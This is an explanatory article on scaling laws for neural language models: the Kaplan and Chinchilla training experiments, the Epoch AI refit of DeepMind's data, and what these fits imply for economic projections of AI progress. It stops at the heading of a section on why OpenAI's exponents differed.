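# Scaling laws for neural language models and their use in economic projections of AI progress

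## What a scaling law says and what an economic projection needs from it

Scaling laws for neural language models are fitted curves that relate a model's average error in predicting text to the model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used in training. An early paper from the Chinese company Baidu, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), reported regular curves of this kind in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The name came into common use after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, presented curves for the type of model that now underlies chatbots.

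AI developers use scaling-law curves to estimate how well a large model will predict text before they pay to train it. Economists and forecasters also use them, sometimes loosely, to project when AI will do a given share of human work and how fast economies will then grow. These projections require the trend to hold for years or decades, whereas a developer needs it to hold only for the next step up in size. The projections also require several other relations, none of them scaling laws, to link errors in predicting text to the output of goods and services.

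### Tokens and loss

Language models process text in tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. In English, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Whole words would be an awkward unit because Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and because the number of distinct words in a collection of text keeps growing as the collection grows, so a fixed list would always leave some out (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). With word pieces, a model can represent a word that did not appear in its training data.

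Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss on this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next token is "all", and 2.53 if it is "that". If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

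The average over many tokens is the model's loss, measured in nats per token (the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). A lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of about one in 20 every time would have a loss of 3 nats, and one that gave it a probability slightly above one in five every time would have a loss of 1.5 nats.

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that this average falls. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer. Developers usually follow this stage, called pretraining, with others that teach the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The classic scaling laws cover only pretraining.

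No amount of training could bring the loss to zero. The text "My sister's name is" could continue with any of hundreds of names, and even a perfect predictor could only give each name its correct probability. Researchers call the loss that a perfect predictor would still have the irreducible loss, written E, and the rest of the loss the reducible loss.

The loss also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing models on such measures only when they share a tokeniser. If one company reports a loss of 2.0 and another reports 2.1, it may be impossible to tell from those figures which model is better.

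### Parameters, training tokens and compute

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the model's size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger model, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token. "Size" is ambiguous for such a model because the developer has to store every parameter, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends mostly on the number of active ones. The early scaling laws were based on simpler models, in which every parameter took part in every prediction.

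The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens that the model processes during training. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), if a developer reuses tokens, for example because text is scarce, each use counts toward D, although the repeats may help less than fresh text.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, a floating point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is the speed of a chip.) Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for C that the field still uses. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which comes to about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

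C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, gives a price of about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip that performs some 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. At that rate, one chip running continuously could complete the training in about five months. Large runs cost more per operation because they need thousands of linked chips with cooling, power and staff.

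Running a trained model, called inference, takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating three tokens takes about as much compute as training on one. *GATE* stresses that training and inference compute differ economically. Training is a fixed cost. Once a developer has paid it, any number of copies of the model can run at the same time, but each use adds an inference cost. Extra inference compute can also improve answers, for instance when a model generates many candidate solutions and a program checks which one works. A curve that relates loss to training compute does not include this improvement.

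### The arithmetic of a small exponent

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss and compute it has the form

L = k × C^(−α)

where k is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a power law is therefore a straight line. Researchers can train a series of small models, draw the line through their losses and read off the loss of a model that nobody has yet trained. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to the many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over which the line held, and not to the size of the exponents, which are small.

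The size of the exponent matters a great deal for projections. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. The table shows the effect of the same exponent on a model that starts with a loss of 3 nats.

| Compute multiplied by | Fall in loss | New loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
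| 2 | 3.4% | 2.90 |
| 10 | 10.9% | 2.67 |
| 100 | 20.6% | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 29.2% | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 49.9% | 1.50 |

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction shrinks, from 0.33 nats for the first to 0.29 for the second and 0.26 for the third. The exponent for model size is a little larger, so the same reduction in loss takes a smaller multiple of parameters than of compute. With ample data, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and halving the loss takes about 10⁴ times the parameters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* shows.

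An 11 per cent fall in loss from 3 nats raises the typical probability of the right token from one in 20 to about one in 14 or 15. We cannot tell from this arithmetic whether the better model is slightly more useful or can do a job that the worse one could not. Concluding from these figures that scaling is hopeless, or not worthwhile, therefore requires an extra premise about how a model's usefulness depends on its loss.

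Projecting loss over time depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a power law implies that loss falls by a constant percentage each year. Tenfold yearly growth would reduce loss by 11 per cent a year, halving it every six years. A graph of AI progress can therefore show steady gains while their cost rises steeply.

When the exponent is small, a small error in it also greatly changes the compute estimate. Halving the loss would take about 100,000 times the compute if the true exponent were 0.06, and more than 30 million times if it were 0.04. That difference of 0.02 would be hard to see on a graph that spans one or two orders of magnitude, but it changes the compute required by a factor of more than 300.

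The irreducible loss complicates all of this. The formula above has no floor, so on paper it lets the loss fall towards zero, which Kaplan and colleagues recognised could not go on for ever. Adding the floor gives

L = E + k × C^(−α)

and now only the reducible part follows the power law. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a 3-nat loss is irreducible and that the exponent for the other half is 0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the total by 0.16 nats, or about 5 per cent, and no amount of compute ever halves it. On log-log axes the total loss bends towards a flat line, and the straight line reappears only after subtracting E. Over a limited range the two formulas can fit the same measurements almost equally well, but the one with a floor then needs a larger exponent. An exponent from one formula is not comparable with an exponent from the other, an easy thing to miss when a projection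 borrows a single number from a paper.

Economists call an exponent of this kind an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. Along a pure power law, the elasticity is constant. With an exponent of 0.05, one per cent more compute always lowers the loss by 0.05 per cent. Many growth models also assume constant elasticities, so a scaling law fits into them easily, perhaps too easily.

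### From spending to output

Six links connect spending on AI to extra economic output. Each later section examines one or more of these links, using a different kind of evidence.

| Link | What a projection has to supply | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Spending to compute | The price of chips, data centres and power | Price and investment records |
| Compute to effective compute | The pace at which algorithms improve | Comparisons of older and newer training methods |
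| Effective compute to loss | A scaling law | Training experiments |
| Loss to task performance | How test results change as loss falls | Benchmark scores |
| Task performance to share of work automated | Which tasks AI can take over, and at what cost | Experiments with professionals, or an assumed curve |
| Share of work automated to output | How much more the economy produces | Growth models and estimates of cost savings |

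Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for how much better algorithms have become. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the operations, each operation counts as two. *GATE* writes the price of a unit of effective compute as 1/(H × S), where H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides and S is the number of effective operations per actual operation. Doubling either H or S halves the price, but better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips.

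A scaling law covers only the third link. Writers on the economics of AI often move from loss to capability without noting that this is a further step. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) first describes scaling laws as showing how much better systems become at prediction, and a few sentences later as a way for researchers to estimate improvements in capabilities. The step may be sound, but it is a separate empirical claim. *GATE* leaves loss out of the chain. It cites the scaling-law papers as grounds for treating compute as the main input, then maps effective compute directly to the share of tasks that AI can perform. This avoids a doubtful link but replaces it with a longer one, for which there is no series of training runs to fit.

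Automation depends on both the share of tasks that AI can do, which economists would call the extensive margin, and the amount of AI labour available for each of those tasks, the intensive margin. An AI system that could do an accountant's job would change little if there were only enough chips to run a thousand copies. In *GATE*, more training compute mainly widens the range of tasks AI can do, while inference compute supplies the "digital workers" that carry them out.

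The last link in the projection is ordinary growth economics, where the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two trench-digging firms that each have two workers and an excavator. One digs a mile a day and the other a mile and a half, so the second has higher TFP. For a whole economy, the Bureau calculates TFP growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of total cost.

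Korinek writes the same idea as Y = A × F(K, L), where output Y depends on capital K, labour L and the level of technology A. AI can enter this formula in more than one place. If it helps people do their present work more cheaply, A rises. If machines can replace people entirely, they add to L, and factories can then produce labour. Much of the disagreement between cautious and dramatic growth forecasts starts with where forecasters put AI in the formula, before they choose a scaling exponent.

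Output also feeds back into the first link, since a richer economy can spend more on chips. *GATE* models this loop explicitly, with part of each year's output going into AI investment. An error at one link therefore spreads to the others. For example, if the model overstates how much work a given amount of compute can automate, it also overstates output, and with it the money available for compute the next year.

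## The training experiments of Kaplan and Hoffmann

Most of the scaling-law numbers that forecasters borrow come from two sets of training experiments. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first in early 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a larger set in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Both groups found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but they disagreed about how a developer should divide that compute between a bigger model and more text. This disagreement changes projections of how much text future models will need, and it indicates how wrong a well-fitted exponent can be.

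### What OpenAI trained

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and each prediction used at most the previous 1,024 tokens. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, the stored numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. Models of different depths fell on a single line when embeddings were excluded, but the trend was less clear when they were included.

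The text came from WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that someone found the page worth reading. It holds 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, of which the team set aside 660 million for testing. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, each time after a batch of about half a million tokens. This came to 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the text.

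The team studied the effect of each input by keeping the others plentiful. For the data law, they trained one fairly large model on subsets of WebText2, some as small as 22 million tokens, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped improving. D in that law is therefore the number of distinct tokens available, regardless of how many times the model was trained on them.

| What limits the loss | Fitted law | Range of the fit | Fall in loss from doubling the input |
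|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Six orders of magnitude | 5.1% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Over two orders of magnitude | 6.4% |
| Compute, well divided | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 3.4% |

C in the last row is in petaflop-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large constants depend on the tokeniser and have no deeper meaning, so only the exponents could carry over to other models. For the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the parameter law gives a loss of about 2.3 nats.

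The compute exponent is partly based on an estimate. Almost all the runs used the same batch size, which wastes some compute, so the team estimated how little each run could have used with a better batch size. The unadjusted measurements gave an exponent of 0.057. At that value, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute, instead of the million times implied by the adjusted exponent.

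All three laws fail once another input runs short. If a developer keeps enlarging a model without adding text, the model starts to memorise its training data and the loss on new text stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid this problem.

Other design choices mattered surprisingly little. When Kaplan's team changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40, holding the parameter count fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent. On books, Wikipedia and other web pages, the loss was somewhat higher than on WebText2, but it fell in parallel as the models grew. Results like these made it seem reasonable to summarize a training run by its compute alone, and economic models that take compute as their main input depend on that simplification.

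### OpenAI's advice on dividing the compute

Under a fixed budget, a developer can train a small model on many tokens or a large model on few. The small model lacks the capacity to use what it reads, and the large one reads too little. Somewhere between them lies the compute-optimal size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how it moves as the budget grows:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Here D is the number of tokens the model processes. The exponents add up to 1 because C ≈ 6ND, so compute can grow only if N or D grows. Ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. For a billionfold increase, the fit gives nearly four million times the parameters and about 270 times the tokens.

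In OpenAI's runs, larger models needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss, which led the team to suggest that "big models may be more important than big data". The most efficient use of compute was therefore to train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually have reached. Researchers at the time usually trained to within a few per cent of that level. The team calculated that, compared with stopping at 2 per cent, this approach reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65 per cent less compute.

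The optimum is also shallow. The team estimated that a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size needs only 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. A developer who guesses slightly wrong therefore wastes little compute, but the optimum is harder to measure, because runs on either side of it end with nearly the same loss and a small bias in the measurements can shift the apparent minimum a long way.

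OpenAI followed its own advice a few months later with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, cites the scaling-law analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The loss followed the compute trend for another two orders of magnitude with only slight deviations, which is evidence for the compute law because nobody had used those runs to fit it. The runs did not test the advice on dividing compute between model size and data, because OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million parameters up, on the same 300 billion tokens and so had no smaller model trained on more text to compare with the largest.

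Results from other kinds of data seemed to support the advice. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. The exponent for the best model size was between 0.64 and 0.75 in every case, close to the 0.73 for language. This consistency surprised them, and they concluded that larger compute budgets should go mostly into larger models. But much the same group had produced all these figures, and a flaw common to their methods could have produced the agreement.

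### Where two of the laws collide

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their recipe, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. According to the data law, loss can fall no faster than D^(−0.095), even for an arbitrarily large model. Together, these limits mean that loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.050). If both trends continue, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

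The team put the crossing at about 10⁴ PF-days of compute, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because a slight change in an exponent moves the crossing a long way. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that by then a model may have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the irreducible loss.

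Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in image models and did not resolve it. They pointed out that some crossing was inevitable, because two power laws with different slopes must meet on log-log axes. They suspected that training becomes more efficient in larger models until the compute curve bends and merges with the data curve. If so, they added, the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

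In early 2020 the OpenAI team described the crossing as "many orders of magnitude away". By the 6ND rule, training GPT-3 took about 3,600 PF-days, a third of the compute at the estimated crossing and well within that estimate's margin of error. DeepMind's Gopher, at the end of 2021, took about 6,700. An economist who used the compute law for a ten-year projection when it was published would therefore have relied on it beyond the team's own estimate of its limit for most of that decade.

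Kaplan and colleagues also listed as an open question whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. They wrote that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. They compared this to economic growth, where total output rises smoothly and the curve doesn't show which technologies are behind it. They had no theory of why the laws held, so they could not say in which circumstances to trust them.

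### DeepMind's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of mostly English web pages, books, news and code.

DeepMind's team set the learning rate differently from OpenAI's. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move after each batch, and developers usually lower it gradually during a run so that training starts with large corrections and ends with small ones. DeepMind's team scheduled this decline separately for each run, so that the rate reached a tenth of its peak at about the end of the run. They then estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

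Hoffmann's team trained models of a range of sizes, up to 10 billion parameters. They did four runs at each size, the longest with 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. They plotted each run's loss against the compute used so far and, at 1,500 levels of compute, picked out the run with the lowest loss. Across the selected runs, model size (N) and token count (D) each scaled as compute to the power of 0.50.

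In the fixed-budget method, Hoffmann's team chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep the total compute the same. For each budget, the final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. Across budgets, the best model size N grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of training tokens D grew as compute to the power 0.51. This is probably now the most widely used of the three methods, though *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that fitting a parabola can bias the result.

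The last method fitted a single equation for the loss, as a function of N and D, to the final losses from all these runs. It gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

In all three estimates, parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use roughly ten times as many of each. OpenAI's exponents would instead give 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. DeepMind's team repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different web collection and on code, and found parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. A later refit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also puts both exponents close to 0.5.

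The differences among DeepMind's own estimates look trivial until someone extrapolates them.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Tokens for a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters | With 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21 trillion | 216 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 27 trillion | 292 trillion |
| Formula for the surface | 0.46 | 0.54 | 94 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

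The token estimates for the trillion-parameter model differ by a factor of more than four, and those for the next size up by a factor of more than six. All of them are far larger than the roughly one trillion tokens that go with a trillion parameters at OpenAI's crossing point. A forecaster who wants to know whether the world's supply of text will hold back AI progress could reach very different answers depending on which estimate in the table they used.

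### Deriving the best split

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite time on a finite amount of text. The team fitted all five numbers together, with a method that gives little weight to outlying runs.

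The best split for a given budget follows from this equation and C = 6ND. With C fixed, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the equation leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the middle term shrinks and the last term grows, because the larger model gets fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which means that the derivative with respect to N is zero:

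−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is 100 times the reduction in loss from a one per cent increase in parameters, and the right side is the same quantity for tokens. The two are equal at the best split. If they were not, the developer could lower the loss without using more compute by moving some of it from one to the other. Economics has the same rule for a firm dividing its budget between two inputs.

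Solving for N and then for D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), about 1.34 with the fitted values. If α and β were equal, both exponents would be exactly one half. The fitted β is a little smaller than α, so the data term shrinks more slowly, and the number of tokens has to grow somewhat faster than the number of parameters to keep the balance.

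With the printed values, the exponents come to 0.45 and 0.55, while Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.46 and 0.54. The difference comes from rounding α and β to two decimal places, which also changes the optimal model size. For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the printed values give an optimum of about 32 billion parameters, compared with the reported 40 billion.

Substituting the best N and D into the equation gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. The reducible part of this loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), an exponent of about 0.15. That is three times OpenAI's 0.050, but OpenAI's exponent applies to the whole loss. At Gopher's budget the lowest achievable loss is 1.93 nats, of which only 0.24 are reducible. A thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 1.77 nats, a fall of 8 per cent, whereas OpenAI's compute law gives a fall of 29 per cent.

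The fitted E of 1.69 is close to the 1.7 nats at OpenAI's crossing point. The two groups used different text and different tokenisers, so the match is probably a coincidence and does not show that they independently measured the irreducible loss of English.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already used the older recipe to train Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as every smaller model in its family. According to the three estimates, the best model for Gopher's compute had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The team counted operations in more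 detail and treated the two budgets as equal.

The loss figures in the table below were calculated by putting each model's size and number of training tokens into the fitted formula. The last row shows measured scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
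| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Extra loss from limited size (nats) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited training (nats) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss according to the formula (nats) | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. By DeepMind's formula, cutting its size by three quarters raises the predicted loss by 0.03 nats, while the extra text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla itself is roughly twice as large as the formula's optimum, but this raises the predicted loss by less than 0.01 nats. In DeepMind's fit, as in OpenAI's, loss at a given amount of compute changes little when the model is somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum.

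Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects on MMLU and lost in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on this test, and human experts score an estimated 89.8. A group of forecasters had expected the best system to reach 63.4 per cent in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year earlier. On a test of reading comprehension at secondary-school level, Gopher scored 71.6 per cent and Chinchilla 82.3. The team also compared how well the models predicted text from 19 collections, measured in bits per byte, which do not depend on the tokeniser. Chinchilla was better on every collection, by between 3 and 16 per cent. However, it was trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. For this reason the team put more weight on the exam-style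 tests.

Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in ways unrelated to size and data quantity. Its training used a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and kept a more precise copy of them, and its tokeniser and mix of text were slightly different. In a trial on a 680-million-parameter model, the new training set-up alone lowered the loss, so some of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU may come from better engineering. Hoffmann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison at a much smaller scale. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, OpenAI's fit gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

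By the formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute. Better division thus raised effective compute roughly fourfold without new chips, though developers can make this gain only once. Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so each token it generates takes about a quarter of the compute. For a business that runs a model billions of times, that saving could easily matter more than the lower loss.

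### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate. OpenAI's team had used one schedule for all their models and measured the loss at intermediate points in long runs. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high and the parameters are still moving in large steps. In a run planned to end at that point, the learning rate would already have fallen and the loss would be lower. The intermediate readings therefore made short training runs look less effective than they were.

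This bias distorts the exponent because it varies with the compute budget. With a small budget the best runs are short, so the readings make them look worse than they are, especially for large models, which get the fewest tokens. The best model size for a small budget is therefore underestimated. With a large budget, runs come closer to their planned length and the bias fades, so the estimated sizes are about right. A line fitted across both ends is too steep, which makes the exponent for N too high.

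DeepMind's team tested the effect by scheduling the learning rate to decline over a longer period than the run would last. The result was clearly worse when the schedule exceeded the run's length by more than 25 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues had tried many schedules and found little difference, but mostly for models trained nearly to their limit. They cautioned that short runs might benefit from a different learning rate, which they had not tried. This caveat, near the end of a long appendix, turned out to be important, although the fits in the main text looked excellent.

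Model size was the other part of the explanation. Many of OpenAI's runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. This difference matters because Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly on log-log axes, so lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data had different slopes. Later researchers have traced part of the gap between the two groups' results to whether each group counted embeddings, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*.

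### How far the evidence reaches

The Chinchilla run was a demanding test because it used about 190 times the compute of the largest of the nine fixed budgets. The much smaller model won, as predicted. But Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable runs at that scale and that they had no runs at intermediate scales. They also trained Chinchilla only once. Two runs can show that 70 billion parameters are better than 280 billion, but they cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.46 from one of 0.50. The token requirements in the table above depend heavily on that difference.

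The DeepMind team named another limitation. Its formulas assume straight lines, but at high compute the best model size seemed to grow more slowly than a straight line implies, so the team thought it might still be overestimating how large the largest models should be. If so, DeepMind's estimates err in the same direction as OpenAI's, but by less.

The runs used for the fits also made less than one pass over the text, so nearly every token was new. The fitted β therefore measures the value of fresh text, not the value of a second or tenth pass over the same text. This is a serious limitation for long projections, because a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need hundreds of trillions of tokens, and developers may have to repeat text to reach that amount. Chinchilla itself went partly beyond the tested conditions, since its 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes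 over the Wikipedia portion of its data.

The experiments show that loss falls predictably with compute over many orders of magnitude for Transformers that use every parameter in every prediction and are trained on mostly English text from the web and books. The evidence for increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion is strong up to about 10²² FLOP, but near 6 × 10²³ FLOP it comes from a comparison of only two models. Both groups fitted scaling laws to loss, and neither fitted one to exam scores. The MMLU results show only that one model with a lower loss also did better on exams.

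## How precisely the exponents are known

Only one of DeepMind's three methods, the fitted formula, describes the loss for any combination of model size and data. It gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size, while the other two gave 0.49 and 0.50. Later reanalyses have explained this discrepancy and most of the larger one between DeepMind's and OpenAI's results. After these reanalyses, the advice on splitting compute between model size and data is still fairly well supported, but the loss curve is much less certain.

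### Rebuilding DeepMind's data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's runs using a scatter plot in the published paper. Each dot's position gives a run's model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. The team recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, set aside five with oddly high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and refitted the same formula.

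| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The original values in the table have more digits than the ones DeepMind printed. Besiroglu's team found them in comments in the paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a run of 100 billion tokens, and this increase accounts for most of the visible misfit between the printed formula and the runs.

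The rest came from a software problem, which DeepMind's team confirmed. They had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Because the resulting numbers were smaller, the fitting software met its stopping rule before it reached the best values.

The same fault produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, while the refit's 80 per cent interval is about 0.05 wide, or some 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as theirs would have taken about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 in the refit.

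The refit removes most of the disagreement between DeepMind's methods. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. The published figure of 94 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters was largely an artefact. The refit gives about 16 trillion, close to the 21 and 27 trillion from the other two methods.

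B and β changed a great deal in the refit, but both fits predict similar losses for typical runs. At 100 billion tokens, the original fit has a floor of 1.69 nats and a data term of 0.30, and the refit has a floor of 1.82 and a data term of 0.20. The totals, computed before rounding, are 2.00 and 2.01. More data could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.30 nats under the original fit and 0.20 under the refit.

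### The exponent for compute

When compute is split optimally between model size and data, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the size term A/N^α falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term falls at the same rate, and so does their sum, the reducible loss. The value of αβ/(α+β) is 0.339 × 0.285 / 0.624 = 0.155 for the original fit and 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714 = 0.178 for the refit. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 88 times the compute under the original fit and 49 times under the refit.

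The refit might look like the more optimistic of the two, but it also has the higher floor. Putting the best N and D into each formula gives these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.76 | 1.86 |

The original fit and the refit give almost the same curve over the range of DeepMind's fixed compute budgets, which ended at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but they separate beyond it. Under the original fit, loss falls to 1.80 nats at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, whereas under the refit no amount of compute brings it that low.

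### Why OpenAI's exponents were different

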